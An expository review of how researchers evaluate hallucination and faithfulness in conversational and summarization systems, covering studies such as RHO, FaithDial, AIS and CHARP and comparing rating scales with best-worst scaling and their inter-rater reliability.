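Ji and colleagues report that RHO's advantage is significant at the 0.05 level. If all 300 judgments per system were independent, *p* would be about 0.008 for its lead over GPT-2 with NPH and just under 0.05 for its lead over BART with NPH. If the three workers always agreed, there would be only 100 independent observations per system, and the *p*-values would be about 0.13 and 0.25. Ji and colleagues do not report agreement between the workers on these labels, so the right values could be anywhere in between. A test that paired replies to the same conversation might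 be more sensitive.

Answers to the second question show that the gain over GPT-2 with NPH came mostly from fewer extrinsic hallucinations. Judgments that found an extrinsic hallucination, alone or with an intrinsic one, fell from 56 to 32, while those that found an intrinsic one fell only from 28 to 25. Compared with BART with NPH, the extrinsic count fell from 47 to 32, a reduction of 32%, although the paper gives it as 46.74%.

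### Judy Davis and Todd Walker

In one of the test conversations, a user has just heard that Judy Davis appears in a film and asks what else they might know her from. The only fact supplied is that she starred in *The Ref*. There are three replies:

- **The human reply:** she also starred in *The Ref* and *My Brilliant Career*.
- **GPT-2 with NPH:** she starred in *The Referendum* and *The Golden Compass*.
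- **RHO:** she also starred in *The Ref*, and has the user seen it?

Judy Davis did star in *My Brilliant Career*, but Ji and colleagues class the title as an extrinsic hallucination because neither the supplied fact nor the conversation mentions it. They give the same label to both of GPT-2's titles, although Davis was not in *The Golden Compass*. The label therefore groups the most informative answer with the wrong one. It is correct as a judgment of faithfulness, but a user asking about Davis cares more about whether the answer is true.

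A reply can also be faithful to its source but false. The graph lists the genre of *The Rise of Theodore Roosevelt* as autobiography, and RHO repeated this, although the book is a biography by Edmund Morris. Ji and colleagues list the reply among RHO's failures only because it sounds mechanical.

Even researchers can check a reply against the wrong source. In another conversation, the supplied fact is that the Minnesota Twins, a baseball team, drafted Todd Walker, and RHO's reply repeats it. The human reply had complained that Walker "drags the team down". Ji and colleagues conclude that "drafted" in the graph should have been "dragged", and they present RHO's reply as an example of intrinsic hallucination. By their definition, RHO's reply is faithful, because the fact supports it and nothing earlier in the conversation contradicts it. It is also true, since the Twins did draft Walker in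 1994. The example comes from the researchers' error analysis, not the workers' labels, but workers who see a human reply could make the same mistake.

### Auditing the human replies

The Judy Davis reply is not unusual. For the audit *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri and colleagues labelled human replies from three datasets. Besides Wizard of Wikipedia, they used CMU-DoG, in which people discuss films with a section of a Wikipedia article in front of them, and TopicalChat, which supplies facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles. Each reply went into one of five categories:

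- **Entailment:** the knowledge supports everything in the reply.
- **Hallucination:** the knowledge does not support the reply, even if it is true. One speaker names a Harry Potter film as their favourite version of time travel.
- **Partial hallucination:** some of the reply has support and some does not.
- **Generic:** the reply conveys no facts, as in "Are you a fan of hard rock?"
- **Uncooperative:** the reply has full support but doesn't engage with the other speaker. A user who can't find a job asks what the wizard does, and the wizard answers with a definition of marketing.

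Two students with a background in linguistics labelled 200 training replies from each dataset. They had trained in discussions with the researchers and had written justifications for 50 replies. Their agreement on the categories, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89 for Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.85 for CMU-DoG and 0.83 for TopicalChat.

| Dataset | Hallucination | Partial hallucination | Total | Full support, including uncooperative |
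|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 32.7% |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4% | 5.1% | 66.5% | 20.3% |
| TopicalChat | 46.8% | 17.1% | 63.9% | 23.4% |

The three datasets would look almost the same with only two labels. The separate category for partial hallucination shows that most flawed replies in Wizard of Wikipedia used the knowledge but added unsupported information, while most in CMU-DoG did not use it at all.

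"More than 60% hallucinated" does not mean that 60% of the replies contain false facts. The researchers also coded what each reply was doing, and at least half of the hallucinations in every dataset were disclosures, meaning opinions, feelings and personal experiences (50.9% in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat). A person who mentions a favourite film in a chat has not made anything up, but the label is still useful because a system that learns from such replies may claim to have a favourite film or a job.

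Four crowdworkers, who had passed a 14-question test and received feedback on their work, then labelled another 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. They answered a series of yes/no questions instead of choosing among five categories, beginning with whether the reply contained anything that the evidence did not support. Their kappa was 0.75 on 500 replies judged by three workers each, and they found hallucinations in 74.4% of the replies. Dziri and colleagues treat this as confirmation of the linguists' 62.0%. It does confirm that the problem is common, but 74.4% is above the 95% Wilson interval for the linguists' figure (55% to 68%), so the two groups probably applied different standards for what counts as a hallucination.

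### Do systems make it worse?

The same two linguists labelled 200 replies per dataset from each of three systems: GPT-2, the BART-based system DoHA, and a version of GPT-2 with the control codes from Google's 2021 study. The table gives the combined share of full and partial hallucinations.

| Source of replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
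| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| GPT-2 with control codes | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that systems amplify the hallucinations in their training data, except for the controlled GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia. The evidence for plain GPT-2 is strong, but the controlled version's increases on the other two datasets, 0.5 and 1.3 points, are far too small to detect with 200 replies. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the human replies came from the training conversations and the systems' replies from the test conversations.

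On Wizard of Wikipedia, full hallucinations rose from 19.7% of the human replies to 66.0% of plain GPT-2's, an increase of 46.3 points, while partial hallucinations fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. The two combined rose by 19.2 points, which the paper mistakenly describes as the growth in full hallucination. A yes/no label would have shown only that smaller increase.

### A category for small talk

BEGIN, the collection of labelled system replies that researchers use to test automatic measures, has only three categories. Dziri and colleagues asked annotators to choose the best description of each reply:

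- **Generic:** it is "too bland or not specific enough to be sharing any new information".
- **Not attributable:** it contains at least some information that the document cannot fully verify, including personal stories and opinions.
- **Fully attributable:** it contains only information that the document fully supports.

The generic category is for replies such as "I don't know about that" and "Hello there!". The researchers reason that admitting ignorance is better than misleading a user, so a measure should not treat the two as equally bad. A separate category also avoids the need to rank small talk, which is a problem with the PICK scale.

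The full collection has 12,288 replies from four systems, each trained on the three datasets from the audit. About 70% were not attributable, 23.5% were fully attributable and 6.4% were generic. Three annotators labelled each reply, and the majority decided its category. The researchers left out the most contested replies, those on which all three annotators chose different categories.

In a pilot study, the researchers tried to split the "not attributable" category into replies that were relevant but unsupported, replies that contradicted the document and replies that were off topic. They gave up because the boundaries were hard to define and annotate. One published example shows why. The document says that Ringo Starr and George Carlin narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine* and that *Pokémon* has more than 750 episodes. DoHA replied that *Pokémon* appeared on television in 1952, that Starr created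 it and Carlin directed it, and that it had 100 episodes. The episode count contradicts the document, and the year has no support in it. The claims about Starr and Carlin attach names from the document to the wrong programme, which annotators could reasonably call either a contradiction or an unsupported claim.

The RHO workers made a similar distinction in their second question. Without an agreement figure, their split between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations is much less trustworthy than the one between faithful and hallucinated replies. In one conversation that Ji and colleagues reproduce, the system calls the film *Windtalkers* science fiction. They class this as extrinsic because the supplied fact names only an actor. But an earlier turn put *Windtalkers* in the same genre as *American Sniper*, and a rater who knows that *American Sniper* is a war film could call the reply a contradiction.

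### Attributable to Identified Sources

Before raters can check a reply, they have to know what it claims. Rashkin and colleagues built their attribution study around this problem and called the method Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. It uses two yes/no questions, and their order matters:

1. The rater sees the conversation and the reply, but not the source, and says whether all of the information in the reply is understandable. If the answer is no, the rating ends there.
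2. If the answer is yes, the source appears. The rater works out what the reply means in the conversation and says whether the source fully supports all of it.

Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "25 years old". To check this reply, a rater has to use the context to expand it into a full claim, "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out", which linguists call an **explicature**. The source gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so the claim follows by subtraction.

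Raters answer the second question by putting "according to the document" in front of the paraphrase and asking whether the result is accurate. Formally, let *s* be a reply, *c* its context, *P* the source and *E*(*c*, *s*) the explicature. The reply is attributable to *P* if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to *P*, *E*(*c*, *s*)". The test does not assess whether *P* itself is right.

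Hiding the source during the first step prevents raters from using it to repair an unclear reply. If a reply uses "he" without identifying the person, a rater who has already read the source will tend to fill in the name and not notice that it was missing. Raters can also flag a task they cannot judge, for example because the text is corrupted or the source requires expert knowledge.

The study used two conversational datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia and QReCC, the second of which consists of factual questions and answers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha and, in brackets, the share of rater pairs who agreed.

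| Dataset | Understandable | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| QReCC | 0.91 (96%) | 0.76 (89%) |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.60 (93%) | 0.79 (88%) |

The alpha of 0.60 understates how well the raters agreed, because almost every reply from most of the Wizard of Wikipedia systems was understandable, and alpha is lower when nearly all the labels are the same.

The published share of supported replies is calculated only from those that passed the first question, so the answers to the two questions need to be read together. On QReCC, 82.6% of the understandable replies from a small T5 model without further training were supported, compared with 87.9% for a version trained for the task. But only 43.0% of replies from the model without further training were understandable, compared with 99.0% for the trained version. Multiplying the two shares shows that 36% and 87% of all the replies judged were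 both understandable and supported.

Rashkin and colleagues also had raters assess human replies, and they found full support for 87.8% of those on QReCC but only 15.6% on Wizard of Wikipedia. The Wizard of Wikipedia figure is less than half of the 32.7% in the linguists' audit, although the samples differ because the AIS raters saw only replies to turns that contained a question mark. Rashkin and colleagues point out that the original wizards were not told to stay within the document and often added their own thoughts.

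Rating is reasonably fast once people know the method. A conversational item took 375 seconds on average in the pilot, when raters had to write justifications. The average fell to 137 seconds at the start of the main study and 73 seconds by the end.

### Inferences that still divide raters

With a binary question, raters must still put difficult cases on one side or the other, and some of the hardest involve ordinary names. One QReCC reply says that John Mayer created a charitable fund in 2002. The document's sentence about the fund has only "mayer", although a later sentence gives the full name. The raters accepted the reply, but the two researchers who checked a sample did not. The researchers attributed such disagreements to doubt about whether the two names refer to the same person. In another case, a reply names Ann Veneman as the winner of an award, but the document has only "she" and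 "veneman". Three of five raters marked the reply as not fully supported.

Arithmetic and background knowledge also make labelling difficult. In one invented example from the paper, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but a rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, which is not in the source, and assume that all three running times are for the cinema versions.

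A project can settle some of this in its instructions, for instance by deciding that a surname is enough if the conversation makes clear who is meant. Rashkin and colleagues leave such decisions to whoever uses the method, so two studies can both report AIS scores but apply different standards for names or inferences.

Majority voting also hides how difficult a case was. The Veneman reply failed by three votes to two, while another reply, which only repeated an earlier turn about the band the Verve, failed by five to none. Each counts as one unsupported reply. Reporting how many decisions were unanimous would distinguish such cases without requiring more ratings, and Rashkin and colleagues suggest something similar for future work.

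### One label per reply or one per statement

Because all the information in a reply must be supported, the label doesn't separate serious errors from minor ones. In the AIS instructions, one failing reply credits six basketball players with four awards each, when the source gives four to only two of them and three to the others. Another correctly names Louis XIV as the king who expanded Versailles, then adds that he was a very good person. The first would mislead a user about four players, while the second only adds a harmless opinion, but both are labelled "no".

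The second problem is that longer replies are less likely to pass. If each statement in a reply has a 95% chance of being supported, and errors occur independently, a reply with one statement passes 95% of the time, one with five passes 77% of the time, and one with ten passes 60% of the time. A system can therefore improve its score by writing less. Real errors tend to cluster, which weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

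Raters can avoid both problems by judging smaller pieces. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) evaluates long answers, each based on several retrieved documents. Checking these answers against their sources is the same task as checking replies in a conversation. The paper's method, RHIO, switches off the parts of a language model that copy information from its input, collects the unfaithful answers that result, and trains the model to tell them from faithful ones. Annotators examined 200 answers for support and rated completeness from 1 to 5.

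| System | Fully supported | Partly supported | Not supported | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 8.1% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.6% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, ordinary training | 76.8% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 3.2 |
| Llama-2-13B with RHIO | 87.5% | 7.6% | 4.9% | 3.8 |

The shares probably count statements rather than whole answers, since 8.1% of 200 answers would be 16.2. The study's automatic measure also works statement by statement.

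The share of supported statements can be much higher than the share of fully supported answers. Huang and colleagues define an answer as unfaithful if even one of its sentences contradicts the documents or cannot be verified from them. If 87.5% of statements are fully supported and errors are independent, only about 51% of five-statement answers would pass that test. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much of the text a reader can trust, while the second measures how often an answer needs no correction.

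Rating completeness separately from support is also useful. GPT-4o's answers were the most complete, while RHIO's were slightly better supported. A scale that mixed the two qualities, as PICK's did, could not have shown this difference.

When raters label each statement, a system can raise its share of supported statements by adding safe material. An answer with one invented statement out of four has 75% support, and adding six sentences copied from the source raises that to 90% without removing the invention. Statements that are each accurate can also mislead when combined. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole summaries because putting events in the wrong order or moving a pronoun can change what supported sentences mean. A study could report both the share of supported statements and the share of replies with no unsupported statement, and would need no extra judgments to do so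 if raters also checked how the statements fit together.

### FaithDial

Because so many human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia are not supported by the knowledge provided, Dziri and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite them to make FaithDial. The workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies. They removed unsupported content, paraphrased the knowledge sentence instead of copying it, and added content to generic replies. If the knowledge did not contain an answer to the user's question, the wizard was supposed to say so and then present the knowledge anyway.

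In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. In the original reply, the wizard says it "absolutely" loves surfing. In the edited reply, it says it is only a bot and is sorry about the user's fear, then describes what a surfer does. Three new workers judged 500 edited replies and rated 94.4% faithful by majority vote, compared with 20.9% of the original replies in the researchers' own audit.

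That figure depends on some exemptions. The knowledge sentence about surfing doesn't mention bots or sympathy, so the edited reply would fail a strict reading of the definition. The researchers allowed the wizard to describe itself as a bot and to express sympathy because a natural conversation needs such remarks. This is sensible, but it means "faithful" in FaithDial is not quite the same label as "fully supported" in AIS.

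Training on the edited replies reduced hallucinations. Three raters judged each of 200 replies per system, and the share with hallucinations was 55.8% for T5 trained on the original data and 23.2% for T5 trained on FaithDial. It was 19.9% for the best system, which was also trained to tell faithful replies from altered ones. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.75 and 0.92 for the qualities they judged.

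The researchers also trained an automatic critic on the labels. On the test set, it flagged only 4.3% of the replies from T5 trained on FaithDial and 1.4% of those from the best system. People found hallucinations in about one reply in five, far more than the critic did. One likely reason is that the critic's training examples of faithful replies were mostly FaithDial's edited ones, so it may have learned to recognise their style.

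### Faithful replies that ignore the conversation

Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*, found a more basic problem, which is that a system can get a perfect score from the critic without seeing what the user said. When they removed the conversation from the input of a system trained on FaithDial, leaving only the knowledge sentence, the share of replies that the critic flagged fell from 0.3% to 0.0%.

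A test of how much systems use the conversation consists of 1,080 rewritten examples from FaithDial. Each has two facts, only one of them relevant, and comes in an easy and a hard version. In one example, a user mentions early on that their sister is a baker in France, and later wonders whether she could work in a different country with good opportunities for bakers. The two facts are that France has 34,000 bakeries and that Germany, where bread is an important part of the cuisine, has about 10,000. In the easy version the last turn mentions France again, but in the hard version the system has to use the earlier mention. A good reply suggests Germany, but a system trained on FaithDial answered the hard version by repeating the figures for both countries.

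Annotators then used a checklist with one item for a proper answer and six for different kinds of failure. Some evaluations of open-ended chat also use checklists for particular behaviours. The table shows the main results and breaks down failures by kind only for the hard version.

| System | Correct, easy | Correct, hard | Repeats all the facts | Only the irrelevant fact | Adds information | Severe or other error |
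|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, trained on FaithDial | 23% | 10% | 49% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GODEL, trained on FaithDial | 21% | 13% | 36% | 31% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on FaithDial | 36% | 27% | 35% | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B, three examples in the prompt | 26% | 13% | 9% | 0% | 37% | 32% |
| ChatGPT, three examples in the prompt | 66% | 56% | 6% | 1% | 13% | 12% |

For the three trained systems, more than half of the replies to the hard version repeated everything or gave only the irrelevant fact. A rater who asked only whether the knowledge supported these replies would have to label nearly all of them as supported.

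Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that training on FaithDial makes systems lose the ability to consider the conversation. The two rows for Llama-2-7B support only part of this. The trained version recited facts much more often, but it also gave correct answers about twice as often on the hard version (27% against 13%), because the untrained version invented so much. Training on FaithDial seems to have replaced some of the invention with recitation, with some overall gain for that model. The low scores on the easy version also suggest that the systems often ignored even the user's last turn, so forgetting earlier turns is not the whole explanation.

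The case against the critic is stronger. It flagged 16.0% of the correct replies people wrote for the test as hallucinated, but only 0.6% of GODEL's replies to the hard version. Annotators found just 13% of those GODEL replies correct. The critic compares a reply with the knowledge but not with the conversation. A suggestion that the sister could move to Germany goes beyond the knowledge, which only describes the country's bread and bakeries, so a strict human rater might also object to it.

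The human evaluation in the FaithDial study was less likely to reward replies that were faithful but didn't sensibly answer the user, because Dziri and colleagues also had raters score how cooperative each faithful reply was. A reply that only recites bakery numbers should score poorly on cooperativeness. But they reported average cooperativeness separately, so readers cannot tell how many replies were both faithful and a sensible answer. The CHARP checklist counts those replies directly.

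## Rating against ranking for factual consistency

Grades and labels both judge one text at a time, but raters can instead rank several texts. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compares the reliability of the two approaches on machine-written summaries of news articles. Factual consistency is close to faithfulness, because it means that a summary agrees with its article. But summaries contain no small talk, and raters don't need a conversation to understand them. The workers also had to check each summary against a whole article, which is harder than checking a reply against one Wikipedia sentence. The exact figures may therefore not apply to dialogue, though the reasons behind them probably do.

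### Best-worst scaling

In **best-worst scaling**, a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst. If the rater picks A as the best of four summaries A, B, C and D, and D as the worst, then A ranks above the other three, and B and C both rank above D. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

Best-worst scaling dates from 1991, but the case for using it on language data comes largely from *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017). The paper lists four weaknesses of rating scales: different raters give the same item different scores, the same rater gives an item different scores at different times, raters favour different parts of the scale, and the scale may have too few or too many points. In best-worst scaling, raters pick only the best and worst items, so they never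 have to choose a number.

Their experiment compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowd workers either rated how positive each term was, from −4 to 4, or picked the most positive and most negative of four terms. Both methods used the same total number of annotations. A term's best-worst score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

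The researchers then measured **split-half reliability**. They randomly divided the annotations into two halves and correlated the scores from each half. Over 100 divisions, the average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed only about 30% as many annotations to reach 0.95. Its advantage was much larger for positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

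Sentiment suits ranking because one word is nearly always a little more positive than another, whereas two summaries can both be completely consistent with their article. Each sentiment term also appeared in eight different sets of four, so its score came from comparisons with many other terms. In the summary experiment, each summary appeared only with the three other summaries of the same article. Those comparisons are enough to rank four systems, but they give little information about how good any one summary is.

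### The experiment

Tang and colleagues drew 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail summaries typically have three sentences, while XSum summaries have one. Systems trained on XSum are known for factual errors. BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM each summarized every article.

The researchers divided each set of articles into 20 blocks of five, with 20 summaries per block. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each block, and no worker could judge more than two blocks. For the ratings, workers considered each summary against its article and answered "Overall, how factually consistent do you find the summary" by choosing very poor, poor, barely acceptable, good or very good. For best-worst scaling, they picked the most and least consistent of each article's four summaries, even if several seemed equal.

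The block design comes from *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), which showed why the total number of raters matters. Steen and Markert simulated studies of equally good systems, with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. When the same three people rated everything, ordinary significance tests found a difference in about 40% of the studies instead of the expected 5%, because each rater's preference for particular systems affected the whole study. With 60 raters, the rate was only about three percentage points too high. They also found that, for the same number of ratings, rating more summaries once each ranks systems more reliably than rating fewer summaries several times.

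### The reliability of each method

Krippendorff's alpha measures how well workers agreed about individual summaries, while split-half reliability measures whether separate groups of annotations gave the four systems similar scores. The paper multiplies both by 100, so an alpha of 0.0443 appears as 4.43. The table uses the ordinary scale and also includes two modified methods the researchers tried.

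| Method | Alpha, CNN/DailyMail | Split-half, CNN/DailyMail | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | 0.044 | 0.456 | 0.220 | 0.928 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.158 | 0.877 | 0.248 | 0.903 |
| Ratings, 1 to 10 | 0.129 | 0.514 | 0.295 | 0.949 |
| Best-worst scaling with size of gap | 0.293 | 0.925 | 0.306 | 0.930 |

On CNN/DailyMail, workers using the five-point scale agreed about individual summaries barely more than they would by chance, and best-worst scaling was far more reliable on both measures. On XSum, the two methods were about equally reliable.

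All the alphas are low, especially compared with the 0.88 for faithfulness in Google's 2021 study. Split-half reliability can still be high when alpha is low, because individual disagreements largely cancel out in an average of 150 ratings.

Other studies suggest that the low agreement is not inherent in the question. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, two experts' scores for 50 answers correlated at 0.96. In *FaithBench* (2024), alpha for hallucination labels on summaries was between 0.58 and 0.75, depending on how the researchers treated borderline cases. *LongEval* (2023) found that people agree more about long summaries when they judge each small unit yes or no than when they grade the whole summary. Asking a crowd worker for a single overall grade is probably close to the least reliable method.

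### How far apart the systems were

The average scores show why the datasets gave such different results. Higher is better in every column.

| System | Ratings, CNN/DailyMail | Best-worst, CNN/DailyMail | Ratings, XSum | Best-worst, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.02 | 3.59 | 3.43 | 3.57 |
| PEGASUS | 3.89 | 3.23 | 3.35 | 3.25 |
| ProphetNet | 3.86 | 3.10 | 3.29 | 3.36 |
| BERTSUM | 3.86 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 2.83 |

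On CNN/DailyMail, the highest and lowest average ratings are only 0.16 points apart. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, so if they were independent, an average of 150 of them would have a standard error of about 0.08. Chance could easily make the order differ between the two halves of the data. On XSum, the range is 0.64 points and the standard error is about 0.11, so the halves should agree much better.

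Tang and colleagues suggest that best-worst scaling did well on CNN/DailyMail because it made workers distinguish between summaries they could otherwise all have rated 5. BART led PEGASUS by 0.36 points in the best-worst scores and by 0.13 in the ratings.

The high figures for XSum are limited evidence of reliability, because a correlation across four systems depends heavily on any system that is far from the rest. Suppose the systems average 3.5, 3.4, 3.3 and 2.8 in one half of the data, and 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 2.8 in the other. The top three systems are in opposite orders, yet the correlation is 0.86. BERTSUM was half a point behind the others on XSum, so a split-half reliability of 0.93 mainly shows that people could consistently identify the worst system. PEGASUS came second under one of the two methods and ProphetNet under the other.

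In the table, the four systems' ratings average 3.91 on CNN/DailyMail and 3.22 on XSum, which fits XSum's reputation for errors, but their best-worst scores average 3.25 on both. Every set of four must have one best and one worst summary, so the average stays the same however many errors the summaries contain. Researchers therefore can't use best-worst scaling to find out how often a system hallucinates, however reliable it is.

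### When there may be nothing to rank

Steen and Markert's result was less favourable to ranking. Raters judged the coherence and repetition of five summaries for each of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, four written by systems and one supplied with the dataset. They either scored the summaries on a seven-point scale or ranked all five without ties.

| Quality | Method | Alpha | Split-half reliability |
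|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Ratings | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence | Ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | Ratings | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition | Ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence but less reliable for repetition. Most repetition ratings were 7, meaning that the summary had no repetition. Steen and Markert suspect that raters often ordered these summaries arbitrarily, and raters told them that the lack of repetition made the summaries hard to rank. They conclude that ratings may be better when many summaries are similar. Tang and colleagues, however, recommend best-worst scaling in that situation.

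Both recommendations can be right, because similar summaries may differ slightly or not at all. A forced choice can reveal a slight difference that a coarse scale hides, but there is no difference to reveal when two summaries are equally free of repetition. Faithfulness also produces many ties, because all fully supported replies are equally faithful. The repetition result is therefore probably the better guide for systems that rarely hallucinate.

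This makes the high reliability of best-worst scaling on CNN/DailyMail harder to interpret. Workers may have noticed small factual differences, or they may have found several summaries equally consistent and chosen the one that read best, which would repeatedly favour the same system. The study did not test which of these happened.

Experiments with language models as judges show that choices between two answers can be arbitrary or based on irrelevant differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models that gave two answers nearly the same score still picked a winner when they had to, but often picked differently when asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that comparisons amplify unimportant differences, such as tone and style. People may be less prone to either fault, but they face the same problem when they have to pick a winner.

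### The size of the gap and the number of points

One of the modified methods partly deals with forced choices. After picking the best and worst summaries, workers scored the difference between them on a three-point scale, and the final ranking used these scores as weights. On CNN/DailyMail, alpha rose from 0.158 to 0.293, probably because workers who saw little difference could record that, so their choices counted for less. The paper presents this method as the most reliable, although ten-point ratings had a slightly higher split-half reliability on XSum.

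Extending the rating scale from five points to ten improved both measures on both datasets. But split-half reliability on CNN/DailyMail rose only from 0.456 to 0.514, so the extra points did little to separate the systems there.

Later evidence for longer scales is weak. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, one of them on summaries. The reliability of the group's scores was 0.957 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.941 from 0 to 10 and 0.953 from 0 to 100. Longer scales might still help three crowd workers restricted to whole numbers, because the students could give fractions on every scale, such as 3.5 out of 5, and a group of 12 leaves little room for improvement. But Roitero and colleagues used crowd workers and also found no benefit from longer scales.

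### Disagreement between raters and over time

Tang and colleagues also counted how often the workers who judged a summary failed to give it the same grade or rank.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Best-worst scaling | 74.71% | 70.25% |
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | 87.75% | 92.25% |
| Ratings, 1 to 10 | 96.00% | 96.25% |

They take this as evidence that workers agree more in best-worst scaling, but much of the difference comes from the number of possible answers. A summary can only be best, worst or in between. Three people choosing at random would fail to match on about 84% of summaries in best-worst scaling, 96% on a five-point scale and 99% on a ten-point scale. The comparison also treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. That is why the ten-point scale looks worst here despite having a higher alpha than the five-point scale.

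Workers didn't agree with themselves very well either. A week after finishing, 43 of them repeated a total of 860 annotations without advance warning. Their ratings on the five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average. If the second rating had been unrelated to the first, the average change would have been roughly 1.1 points on CNN/DailyMail and 1.5 on XSum, judging by how widely the ratings varied.

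In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment, workers who rated a term twice gave a different answer 37% of the time, and those answers differed by 1.27 points on average. Averaged over all repeated ratings, the change was about 0.47 points, or 6% of the length of their scale, compared with 23% for the summary ratings. Some of the repeats came only minutes apart, though, and rating a term is easier than checking a summary. Tang and colleagues give no equivalent figure for best-worst scaling, so their experiment doesn't show that rankings are steadier over time.

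Workers also used different parts of the scale, which researchers call **scale region bias**. If one worker's grades for a block run from 2 to 4 and another's from 3 to 5, the ranges share one point of a combined span of three, so their overlap is 0.33. With five-point ratings, the average overlap was 0.67 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.88 on XSum. With ten-point ratings, it was slightly lower, at 0.61 and 0.82. Tang and colleagues suggest that more varied summaries lead workers to use more of the scale.

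Such differences lower alpha but have less effect on the comparison between systems, because each worker judged all four.

### Raters who agree and are wrong

Even a reliable method can give wrong results, because raters can make the same mistakes.

In *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), three freelancers from Upwork checked 96 machine-written summaries of short stories, sentence by sentence. Their agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, but they found only 35 of the 60 summaries eventually judged unfaithful. The other 25 contained errors that the researchers found themselves or that other freelancers confirmed after seeing suggestions from GPT-4.

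The choice of raters also made a large difference. In a preliminary test with one label per summary, Mechanical Turk workers found 97% of the story summaries faithful, Upwork freelancers 64% and the researchers 45%. Stories are harder to check than news, but this result gives reason to doubt the generous ratings that Mechanical Turk workers gave the CNN/DailyMail summaries.

Raters can also share a lenient standard. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge every sentence in the summaries of four benchmarks. They compared these judgments with human labels for whole summaries. Human raters are supposed to label a summary unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. On two benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average of the sentence judgments than with the result of applying this rule to them, whichever model made the judgments. On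 the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

Model errors could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm fails a summary under the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked a sample by hand and found the error rates low enough for their method. They also reviewed sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labeled "faithful" and found that between 50% and 89% were real errors, depending on the benchmark. Asking raters how consistent a summary is "overall" encourages the same averaging, and raters who all average will agree with one another.

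Low agreement is also hard to interpret. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people rated 100 answers from a system that searches a Danish encyclopedia. Faithfulness averaged 4.78 out of 5, and alpha was 0.01. The paper attributes the low alpha to the lack of variation, but alpha was high for the equally uniform fluency grades in the Google study. Almost all the answers may well have been faithful, but an alpha of 0.01 gives no evidence that the raters could identify the ones that weren't.

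### Tests with a known order

A better test of a rating method uses texts whose quality researchers have deliberately varied. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 legal tasks in *JudgmentBench*. They prompted a language model to produce work at three levels of quality, then had practising lawyers either score it against a list of criteria or compare two pieces at a time. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for scores, and comparisons took less than half as long. Single comparisons matched the intended order only 67% of the time, against 54% for scores, so the high correlation came from combining many judgments.

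Comparison also did better in other recent studies. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that experts judging paintings were more consistent when they compared two than when they scored one. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people judged how well captions fit images, and their comparisons were faster, more accurate and more consistent than their direct ratings. Judging captions is closer to judging faithfulness because the rater checks a text against a source.

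None of these three studies measured faithfulness. The legal design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could take a fully supported reply, add one invented fact to make a second version and two to make a third, and see which method recovers the order. Including pairs of different but fully supported replies would also show how often raters who are forced to choose prefer one reply when both are equally faithful.

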